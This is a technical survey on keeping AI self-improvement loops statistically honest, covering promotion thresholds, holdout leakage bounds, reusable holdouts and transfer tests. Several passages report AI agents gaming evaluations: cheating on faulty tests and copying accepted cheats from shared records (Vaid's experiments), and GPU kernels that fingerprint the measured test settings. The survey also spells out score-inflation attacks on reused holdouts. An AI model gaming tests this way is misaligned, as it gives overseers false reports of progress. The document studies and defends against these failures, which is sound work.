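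Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the bar must rise to some extent as promotions accumulate. They construct a proposer that combines small real improvements with random quirks that make no difference on average. When the loop promotes a candidate, its quirk probably happened to help on the validation tasks. After enough promotions, the proposer, which never sees a score, can overfit by submitting a candidate that adds all the lucky quirks again and contains no real improvement. This candidate scores well on the validation tasks but no better than the incumbent on other tasks. The proof doesn't quite cover REUSE's exact test, but REUSE's bar rises at a similar rate.

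### REUSE on 250 tasks

In round 1 of the example, with α = 0.05 and four candidates, each comparison gets a budget of

0.05 × ½ × ½ / 4 = 0.003125

Half of that, about 0.0016, goes to the sign test. With 25 disagreements, a worthless candidate wins at least 20 with probability 0.0020 and at least 21 with probability 0.0005. A candidate must therefore win at least 21, which is a measured gain of at least 6.8 points.

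Suppose the loop has made three promotions by round 20. It could have done so in 62,016 ways, leading to 248,064 possible comparisons. The sign test's share of the budget is then about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. The probability of winning 25 out of 25 by chance is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, about 2,500 times that share. To pass, a candidate would have to disagree with the incumbent on at least 37 tasks and win all of them.

| Rule | Wins needed out of 25, round 1 | Wins needed, round 20 after three promotions | Worthless change passes, round 1 | Real 5-point gain passes, round 1 |
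|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 13 | 13 | 50% | over 99% |
| PACE | 19, or fewer after an early lead | same | 2.8% | 67% |
| Even split over 80 tests | 21 | 21 | 0.05% | 21% |
| REUSE | 21 | more than 25 | 0.05% | 21% |

The 50% in the first row is slightly higher than the earlier 46% because an odd number of disagreements can't end in a tie. The even split and REUSE start at the same bar, but the even split's guarantee doesn't hold if the loop reuses its tasks.

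More tasks lower the bar. If d is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

√(2 × d × ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n)

so four times as many tasks cut it in half. The exact sign test gives these minimum measured gains when the systems disagree on 10% of tasks:

| Tasks | Round 1 | Round 20 after three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.8 points | impossible |
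| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points |

A candidate with a real gain of 1 point would need about 9,000 tasks for an even chance of passing in round 1, and about 45,000 in round 20. Neither is practical for an agent that takes minutes per task.

Testing less often takes fewer resources than adding tasks. The loop can compare candidates on separate development data and submit only the most promising one to the validation tasks. In the formula, K then falls to 1, and t counts only the rounds with a submission. If the loop has made three promotions in four submissions, the fifth candidate needs 23 wins out of 25, which is still demanding but possible.

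### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues compared these rules in the forest-cover loops described earlier, with either 2,000 or 10,000 reused examples. The proposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited the settings of a standard machine-learning pipeline, such as the model type, features and learning rate. They ran each rule 30 times at each size.

| Rule | Promotions per run, n = 2,000 | False promotions in 30 runs, n = 2,000 | Final true gain, n = 2,000 | False promotions in 30 runs, n = 10,000 | Final true gain, n = 10,000 |
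|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with any gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| 5% test per candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Even split over 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

The 5% test stands in for PACE, but with a fixed sample size, and the even split stands in for SGM. With 2,000 examples, the even split rejected so many real improvements that it lost two thirds of the achievable gain, but with 10,000 it lost very little.

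REUSE did much better than the even split at n = 2,000, more because of how the loop chose which candidates to test than because of its budget formula. The loop first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only when its lead there was statistically clear. In ten further runs, it tested an average of 4.3 candidates per run on the reused examples. Each promotion could then combine several small edits into one large, easily detected gain. The smallest true gain from any REUSE promotion at n = 2,000 was 1.2 points. In a variant that tested a candidate in every round, REUSE made only about one promotion per run at n = 2,000, much like the even split.

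The other rules' proposers also saw development results, but their promotion decisions depended only on the reused examples. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a strict test with that of a large screening set. Sun and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment with 10,000 reused examples, only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission. Without the final test, the loop made 6 false promotions in 10 runs. With it, the loop rejected all 9 candidates that brought no improvement and made 47 promotions, all real. The final gains were again similar.

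### What a stricter bar buys

At n = 2,000, accepting any gain produced 75 false promotions and REUSE produced none, but the stricter rule did not improve final accuracy in this experiment. The final gains were 7.04 points when accepting any gain and 7.02 with REUSE, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.25 points.

Mistakes in this experiment were small and easy to reverse. The worst promotion under the any-gain rule lost 0.9 points, and the loop had up to 200 rounds to make up for it. The proposer was a small model choosing values for eleven settings, and later edits could easily change any of them back. Many runs under different rules ended with exactly the same gain of 7.24 points, so they probably kept finding the same few good configurations. Edits to an agent's code and memory can go wrong in many more ways, and a bad one can be much harder to find and remove.

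The stricter rule did make the record of the run more reliable. A reviewer would examine about 3 changes, all real improvements, instead of 13. The gain on the reused examples overstated the true gain by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 for the any-gain rule, although a fresh test set would also correct that error. REUSE's certified minimum is less useful because it averaged 0.74 points in the ten further runs, while the actual gain was 6.4.

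Strict rules also block many changes that would have done no harm. Wu and colleagues compared SGM with testing each candidate separately at the 5% level, using simulations where the true effect of every change was known. SGM reduced the share of runs with a false promotion from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only false promotions were changes with no effect. SGM also accepted fewer useful changes and ended with lower performance in all four settings.

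The best comparison on language-model agents is in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026). The loops edited an agent's reasoning instructions, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, using 200 validation examples and 300 test examples. Gao, Qi and Cui tested two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, and ran each combination five times.

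Gao and colleagues' own rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad promotions rather than the chance of making any mistake. Each promotion therefore increases the error allowance for later tests, so the bar can rise less steeply. A correction for reuse makes a test stricter when the loop has already used more of its examples.

| Rule | Average final gain | Share of promotions that were false |
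|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 23.6 points | 46% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 3% |

The table omits two versions of SGM because they accepted almost no changes. One accepted none in 30 runs, and the other accepted three.

Final gains were again close on average, but the gap between the rules varied by task. On one question-answering benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 65% of the any-gain rule's promotions were false, and it gained 7.9 points, compared with 11.6 for TRUST. In two of the six combinations, the any-gain rule finished highest. Its runs were less steady, though, and their largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points, compared with less than 0.1 for TRUST. Even if final scores are similar, these falls matter to a builder who might stop the loop at any time or who deploys each new incumbent immediately. With only 300 test examples, some promotions are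 probably mislabeled.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. At the experiment's settings, it doesn't cover losses smaller than 10 points, and it limits the expected share of promotions with larger losses only to 30%. It also assumes that the correction for reused examples is large enough, and Gao and colleagues give no way to determine the right size from data.

None of these rules can detect an evaluation shortcut, and raising the acceptance threshold can increase the share of promoted changes that contain one, as in the earlier example with a 5-point threshold.

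The rule should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If changes are easy to undo and the final system will face a separate test, a 5% test for each candidate removes most false promotions and keeps many of the useful ones. An error limit for the whole run is better when the loop deploys its promotions without review, or when someone will rely on every promotion being real. With only a few hundred tasks, such a limit is workable only if the loop screens candidates on other data and submits a few large, combined changes.

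## Limiting what the proposer learns from held-out data

Held-out tasks stop being held out once results on them influence the next proposal, even if the proposer never sees the tasks. REUSE limits this effect by letting the proposer learn only which candidate the loop promoted, while most loops reveal much more.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only scores. A contestant submits k random sets of answers to n yes-or-no questions and learns what share of each set is correct. The contestant then keeps the sets that score above half and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set is, by chance, slightly better than guessing on these particular questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 250 questions and 250 random submissions, the final score would be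 about 71%, although the contestant would still average 50% on new questions.

### The channels

Leakage is the information about evaluation data that reaches the proposer. A message that can take 2ᵏ different values carries at most k bits. For one candidate tested on 250 pass-or-fail tasks, the usual channels compare as follows:

- An accept-or-reject decision carries at most 1 bit.
- An overall score takes one of 251 values, which is about 8 bits.
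- Per-task results carry up to 250 bits, and they also tell the proposer which tasks to work on.
- Error messages and logs can carry thousands of bits. A message such as "expected 36, got 24" gives away the answer.
- A shared history passes all of this on to later rounds and to other proposers. Restarting the proposer with an empty context removes no leakage if it then reads the archive.

### The reusable holdout

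Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for checking many findings against the same holdout set. The analyst, here the proposer, has full access to a separate training set. Each query asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's pass rate. Thresholdout handles a query in four steps:

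1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold T plus random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could already compute.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, and subtracts 1 from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

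An analyst whose findings hold up on the holdout data therefore learns only that they do. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any single holdout example would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. This makes it hard to tailor a candidate to particular examples.

Suppose the analyst makes m queries and wants every answer to be within τ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − β. Thresholdout guarantees this until the analyst has overfitted the training set B times, provided that the number of holdout examples is at least of the order of

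(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The first factor is roughly the holdout size that m queries would need even if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. Only queries that overfit use up the budget.

The constants in Thresholdout's proof make its guarantee useless for small sets. Checking 80 candidates to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes about 1.3 million tasks, even with a budget of one. Thresholdout may work much better in practice, but a builder with 250 tasks can't rely on the guarantee. The training and holdout tasks must also come from the same distribution. If the training tasks are easier, even candidates that haven't overfit will use up the budget.

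Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of failed checks. Its guarantee comes from limiting the number of possible answer sequences. In 80 checks with at most three failures, there are at most 85,401 such sequences, so adaptivity can multiply the probability of a wrong verdict by at most 85,401.

### The Ladder

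Blum and Hardt used a similar counting argument to design a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores the best score released so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a step size η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of η, and stores it. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant can't tell how close the submission came.

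Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the stored score can improve only about 1/η times. Anyone could reconstruct the whole history of feedback from a short list of when it improved and to what value. Blum and Hardt proved that, after k submissions and with a suitable step size, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n), as in the voting attack. Increasing the number of submissions, k, from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 but only doubles log k.

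The Ladder achieves this with a weaker guarantee than Thresholdout's, since it estimates only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions, so an ordinary leaderboard, which scores every submission, can't match the Ladder's guarantee.

For 250 tasks, the Ladder's guarantee is no more useful than Thresholdout's, because it allows an error of more than 50 points with 80 submissions and a step of 10 points. Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version that releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference, or about 2 points in the 250-task example. When they tested it on 4,000 labels against a voting attack adapted to it, the bias was no larger than expected from picking the luckiest of the random submissions.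 On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

One standard error is a low threshold for promotion, since a candidate that is no real improvement exceeds it about 15% of the time. A loop could use the Ladder to limit feedback and a stricter test to decide promotions.

Parallel proposers weaken the protection if each has its own Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. A builder who runs ten proposers at once should compare all their changes with one shared best score.

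### Deriving the leakage bound

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a bound on how far a measured score can exceed the population score. The bound applies when the loop reuses N tasks drawn at random from the population, scores lie between 0 and 1, and the proposer receives k bits in total. It covers any kind of feedback with a finite number of possible messages.

If the proposer's own random choices are fixed, the possible histories of feedback form a tree of candidates that someone could write out before seeing any tasks, as in the argument for REUSE. With k bits of feedback, the tree contains at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates, including the starting system.

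Every candidate in the tree is therefore independent of the tasks, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one. The probability that its measured score exceeds its population score by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²). The union bound adds up these probabilities, so the chance that this happens to any candidate in the tree is at most

2ᵏ⁺¹ × exp(−2Nr²)

Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability β and solving for r gives

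r = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

With probability at least 1 − β, no tested candidate's score is more than r too high. For large k, r grows as √(k/N). The proof does not depend on the proposer's strategy or intentions.

For 250 tasks, 20 rounds, one candidate a round and β = 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Feedback in each round | Bits over 20 rounds | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 points |
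| Accept or reject | 20 | 19 points |
| Number of tasks passed | 159 | 48 points |
| Pass or fail on every task | 5,000 | over 100 points, so no guarantee |

The 9 points in the first row are ordinary sampling error. REUSE gets more out of the same tasks because it uses paired comparisons.

Limiting the number of promotions also helps. Twenty answers can form about a million histories, but only 1,351 of them contain three or fewer promotions. If the builder decides in advance to stop after three promotions, the radius for the final incumbent falls from 19 points to about 14.

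Gallego gives the example of a ten-round search. If each round returns one bit, guaranteeing the final score to within 0.1 of the score range takes about 530 settings. If each round returns three scores as 64-bit numbers, the proposer can receive 1,920 bits, and the guarantee takes about 67,000 settings. The GPU-kernel searches in the same paper used only three settings per task, and some of their gains disappeared in a new setting. The figure of 64 bits per score is an upper limit, since most digits of a measured score are noise or repeat what the proposer already knows. Rounding scores before releasing them is an easy way to lower that limit.

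### A one-bit attack that matches the bound

A better proof could improve the constants in this bound but not the √(k/N) growth. Gallego shows this with an attack that uses only information about which of two programs has the higher measured score.

The attack requires programs that can identify which task they are running on. Suppose they can sort tasks into m equally common types. The proposer pairs up the types and, for each pair, writes a program that scores σ higher than a reference program on one type, σ lower on the other, and the same on all the rest. It then asks whether this program scores at least as well as the reference overall. The answer shows which of the two types is more common among the N tasks.

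After m/2 questions, the proposer writes a final program that does better on the more common type in every pair and worse on the other. Both types are equally common in the population, so the final program's true score is the same as the reference's. Its measured score is higher by

(σ/N) × the sum over all pairs of the difference between the two counts

A typical difference between two counts is on the order of √(N/m). Summing m/2 of them gives a total inflation on the order of σ√(m/N), and Gallego proves that the average inflation is at least an eighth of that. The attack uses k = m/2 bits, so the inflation grows as √(k/N), as the bound does.

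In Gallego's simulations, the inflation was about 0.56 × σ√(m/N). For 250 tasks, 20 questions and the largest possible σ (half the score range), that is about 11 points. The bound for the same number of bits is 19 points.

### Why reused benchmarks often hold up

Researchers have reused public benchmarks for years without damage on this scale. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final results on separate data and found little sign of serious overfitting.

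Bertran and colleagues then tested agents built on Claude Opus as automated researchers. The agents edited training scripts for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, some for several hundred rounds. Although the agents saw exact validation scores, those scores stayed close to the scores on data they never saw.

A second agent then summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. A third agent, with no access to the validation data, tried to reproduce the result from the summary alone. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original score or beat it. Details that exploit chance patterns in thousands of examples would not fit into such a short summary, so the successful strategies probably contained few of them. The formal guarantee is weak, though, because with 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens,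 it allows an error of about 20 points.

These results are consistent with the leakage bound, which is the maximum that the feedback could reveal about the sample. Asking whether a different optimiser helps would get the same answer on almost any large sample, so the answer reveals little about this one. The attack uses questions whose answers depend entirely on which examples happened to be sampled. Blum and Hardt suggest that careful researchers are also protected because they respond only to clear improvements, which amounts to running the Ladder by hand. Bertran and colleagues mention another explanation from earlier work, that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes comparisons between them less noisy.

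Agent loops often lack these protections. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for most tasks, while an agent loop may have a few dozen. When real gains are no larger than the noise, many accept-or-reject answers depend on luck, so they reveal something about the sample. An edit to a prompt can also name a particular task.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often language models reported a false effect after revising their analyses in response to results. The data came from randomised experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The models had ten rounds to revise their analyses after seeing the estimated effect and its confidence interval. The 95% intervals they reported wrongly indicated an effect 11.1% of the time, compared with 7.5% for their first analyses, written before they saw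 any results. Revising the analyses therefore added about 3.6 percentage points, much less than ten independent attempts would have, probably because the successive analyses were similar.

Severe overfitting is also easy to produce on purpose. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents trained on the validation data. The summary test caught all 38 because the third agent could not reproduce the inflated scores from 128 tokens. The test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

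### Feedback on several criteria

The Ladder protects a leaderboard because new records are rare. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria. For example, three systems might have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two kinds of task. Each system is the best under some weighting of the two kinds, so each counts as a new record under that weighting and triggers feedback.

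Allouah and Duchi proved that for a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only as log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the required size grows as √k, as it does for general adaptive queries.

They also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one condition, the attacker saw only new record overall scores. In the other, the attacker saw each submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every criterion.

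| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacker ranks first on the reused data but not on held-out data | 49% of trials | 95% of trials |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than most loops would make, so the experiment shows what the feedback permits but doesn't measure how often ordinary development goes wrong. Still, a loop that promotes a candidate for being best at any one of ten kinds of task is less protected than one that uses a single score.

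### Sealed audits

A sealed audit uses fixed data that the proposer can't choose, alter or inspect, and releases only limited results. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, studied a learning system that earns a reward in each step equal to the fall in its loss on such an audit. If the loss rises, the reward is negative. Over T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

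total reward = initial audit loss − final audit loss

The system can therefore accumulate reward only by ending up better on the audit. On a finite audit set, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many steps the system takes, where Δ is the largest difference between the measured and true loss for any version the system could reach. But Δ becomes large if the system can memorise the audit data, so taking many steps is harmless only while the data stays sealed. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on 24 examples per task type, its apparent progress was +2.39 while its true progress was −1.50.

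The negative rewards are essential. Without them, the system could get worse and recover repeatedly, and collect a reward for each recovery. A similar mistake occurs when a report on a self-improvement loop adds up the gains from all promotions but leaves out later losses. Comparing the last system directly with the first avoids this.

Mittal and Gupta also attacked a 200-example audit set with 8,000 queries. When the audit returned exact scores, the attacker inflated its apparent progress by 3.24, about twice the theoretical limit of 1.64 for ordinary sampling error. Scoring each query on a fresh random subset reduced the inflation to 1.37, below the limit but still large. Using the Ladder, rounding the scores, or releasing only one score reduced it to zero. With exact scores, the inflation no longer exceeded the limit once the set contained 3,200 examples.

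SEAL's hidden audit is another example. Guo and colleagues keep the audit data separate from the final evaluation, because repeated decisions would otherwise gradually leak information about that evaluation. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) describes a similar design for robot control. The system trains with its own judge, which it may also update, but each new version is kept only if it passes a test on a sealed judge. Both judges score every version, so the builder can see when their scores start to disagree.

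### Fresh tasks

New tasks remove the effect of past leakage, because earlier feedback contains nothing about them. He et al. propose a rule called Lock Before Reveal that uses each batch of data twice. The agent fixes its analysis before seeing a batch, evaluates that analysis on the batch, and may then study the results to improve its analysis of later batches. In the experiments with no real effect, the false positive rate fell from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the same as for analyses with no search.

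A self-improvement loop could follow the same rule by freezing a candidate, testing it on new tasks, and only then releasing the full logs. This requires a steady supply of new tasks. Splitting the 250 tasks into five batches of 50 would raise the standard deviation of a measured gain from 2 points to about 4.5. The rule is better suited to loops that can easily generate tasks than to loops that depend on a fixed benchmark.

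Even one new task set can show that gains do not generalise. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran prompt and harness optimisers on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks, then introduced a second set. GEPA made strong gains on the first set, but they carried over weakly or not at all to the second.

Rewording old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) uses agents to rewrite the task descriptions in a chip-design benchmark without changing their meaning, then checks whether each model still succeeds. This catches models that depend on the wording, but it would miss a model that had memorised the solution and could still recognise the problem.

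### What less feedback costs

A proposer that receives only an accept-or-reject result can't distinguish an edit that narrowly failed validation from one that broke the agent. It also can't identify which tasks failed or why. Withholding information can hurt performance, as in ImpossibleBench, where hiding the tests made agents worse at ordinary tasks.

Restricting feedback can have very little effect on the proposer's performance, though. Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiments with a version of the Ladder that returned only one bit, which told the agent whether its model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents matched or slightly beat the held-out performance of agents that saw exact scores. For the five classification tasks, limiting each run in advance to 50 queries and seven improvements also gave guaranteed margins of error of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The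 one-bit agents still had the training data and could study their own training runs in detail. The experiment therefore supports hiding validation results from a proposer that has plenty of other information, but it doesn't show that one bit alone would be enough.

In practice, the proposer can get detailed feedback on tasks that aren't used to decide which changes to keep. *AgentAssemble* (Fu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that assembles 3D models of objects such as doors and drawers. After each attempt on a training object, a script reported which joints were wrong and by how much, but left out the correct values. A second agent used these reports to rewrite the first agent's instructions and tools. The loop kept the new version only if it scored at least 1.5 standard errors higher on separate validation objects. On kinds of objects that appeared in neither set, the average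 score rose from 0.474 to 0.681.

Dividing the data makes each decision noisier. If the team in the 250-task example moved 100 tasks to a fully visible development set, the standard deviation of a measured gain would rise from 2 points on all 250 tasks to about 2.6 on the remaining 150. That modest increase is worth accepting because the proposer can then read complete logs from the development tasks, which can also screen out weak candidates.

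### When the shared history contains a cheat

The leakage bound accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen. A proposer that sees a shared history can also learn an evaluation shortcut that works on every task, possibly even when the shortcut is marked as rejected.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass only by writing code aimed at that test, which its instructions forbade. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted, labeled as accepted or rejected by the system.

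Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then read the record still cheated. In a separate test, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted label works as permission, and that the record also supplies a working method that an agent might not have found alone. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still read the method in the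 record.

The habit of cheating could carry over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline.

A self-improvement loop should therefore keep the code of known cheats out of anything the proposer reads. Vesper's rule of barring suspected hacks from becoming parents isn't enough if their code remains in a searchable archive. Auditors still need the full record, but the proposer could receive a short warning instead. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that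 the system had accepted the cheat; in that case, 82% of agents still cheated.

The exact rates probably won't carry over to other loops. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no honest solution could pass all the tests, which made cheating unusually tempting. Results also varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. A builder can measure a particular proposer's susceptibility by placing a known cheat in a test copy of the history and counting how often the proposer reuses it.

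## Testing whether a gain transfers

A loop that leaks little about its validation tasks can still promote changes that work only under its own test conditions. A transfer test checks for this by measuring the gain again on tasks, settings, models or domains not used in the search.

### What each kind of transfer rules out

Suppose the final coding agent in the 250-task example beats the original by 15 points. It may be better at coding, but it may also have been lucky, adapted to these tasks or to the benchmark's conventions, or learned to work around the quirks of one language model. Different transfer tests distinguish between these explanations.

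| What changes | If the gain survives, it isn't only due to | It may still be due to |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks, within one benchmark | Luck or memorisation on the selection tasks | A pattern that runs through the whole benchmark |
| The settings of a task, such as input size | Code tuned to the measured settings | Code for other settings that the proposer could guess |
| The base model | Workarounds for one model's weaknesses | A pattern in the benchmark, which could help any model |
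| The domain | Tricks specific to one kind of task | The repair of a basic fault in a weak starting agent |

The easiest test is to run the changed system on new tasks from the same benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a loop that modified a harness using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on 34 others. Compared with the original harness, the chosen version scored 1.2 points higher with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4, and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. The paper attributes this to severe overfitting, but 34 tasks are too few to confirm that. If each harness were run once per task and their results differed on 10% of tasks, the measured gain would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

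*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) studied 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark. In 21 of them, the revised harness improved on the search tasks by more than chance would explain, but five of those 21 harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The study also audited each harness for shortcuts and extra computation, and in two of the five, neither explained any of the gain. Testing a harness on new tasks is therefore necessary even when an audit finds no problems.

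Passing such a test isn't enough either. One of the loops built a harness for a small model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The harness solved every search task without calling the model, using 503 lines of rules that included a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. ALFWorld builds its tasks from fixed templates, so a program like this can do well on new ALFWorld tasks and be useless anywhere else. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a loop that makes such a narrow solution harder to produce by drawing each training batch from five benchmarks in different domains, and tests the result on five more.

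### Three measured settings and a hidden one

Gallego tested transfer to new settings of the same task in the GPU-kernel searches mentioned earlier. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) each tried to speed up a working kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for each of 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Of the 66 searches, 65 finished.

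In each round, the model wrote one new kernel, and the loop ran it on three settings, such as three input sizes. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the speeds on these settings, each as a fraction of the most the hardware could sustain, the selection score is

S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

An incorrect output on any setting made the score zero. The loop kept a new kernel if it scored strictly higher than the current one, and the model received the speed and correctness results for each setting. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel on a fourth setting that the loop had never used. The kernels read each setting's parameters at run time. Nobody told the models to cheat, and the instructions required the kernels to work for any permitted values.

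In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of those (30%), the gain failed to transfer, because the kernel was less than 5% faster on the hidden setting or produced wrong output. Twelve of the 16 failures were mild, with the kernel running within about 12% of the original speed on the hidden setting. Of the other four kernels, one ran at roughly a third of the original speed, one ran at roughly a quarter, and two produced wrong output.

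### A kernel that was fast only when d was 2

Opus 4.7's kernel for the sumcheck task shows how this happens. Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies matching entries of d tables and adds up the products. d was 2 in all three measured settings.

In the fourth round, the model added a branch for d = 2, with hand-arranged code that needed only three multiplications per pair of entries. All other values of d used a general loop. The model described its change as a fast path for d = 2, "the benchmark case". The self-improvement loop promoted the change, and the final kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings. On the hidden setting, which had d = 3 and a different number system, the kernel used the general loop and ran 0.90 times as fast as the original.

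This is fingerprinting, which means making behaviour depend on recognising the test conditions. The instructions had banned fixing parameter values in advance. The kernel complied with this by reading d at run time, but then checked whether it was 2. A general speed-up was possible, since GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task was 10.1 times as fast on the measured settings and 4.28 times as fast on the hidden one.

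### Four grades of failure

Gallego graded each failure by its cause.

| Grade | What happens | Cases | Example: speed-up on measured settings, then on the hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The kernel is fast on the measured settings, and correct but slow on others | 9 | 8.14, then 0.90 |
| B | Code that the measured settings never run contains an error | 2 | 36.5, then wrong output |
| C | The instructions reveal the hidden setting, and the kernel has a branch for it | 4 | 3.92, then 4.08 |
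| D | The method suits the statistics of the measured data | 3 | 6.87, then 1.02 |
| Benign | The hidden setting leaves no room for more speed | 2 | 1.40, then 1.01 |

Grade A doesn't require an explicit branch. In a task that multiplies long binary numbers, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use a small table for each thread. The measured settings used the routine 3 times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast. The hidden setting used it 15 times, the tables no longer fitted in the processor's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed. The model optimised what the loop measured and never mentioned the hidden setting in ten rounds of reasoning.

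In the grade B example, Gemini wrote code for two number systems, but the measured settings used only one. The code for the other contained a constant that was off by 5, and the search could not have revealed the mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote the same part with the right constant, and its kernel was 46.0 times as fast on the measured settings and 27.2 times as fast on the hidden setting.

The grade D example involved sorting points into buckets. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to a single worker. The points were spread evenly across the buckets in the measured data, but in the hidden data about 38% of them belonged in one bucket, so one worker had to do much of the job while the others waited.

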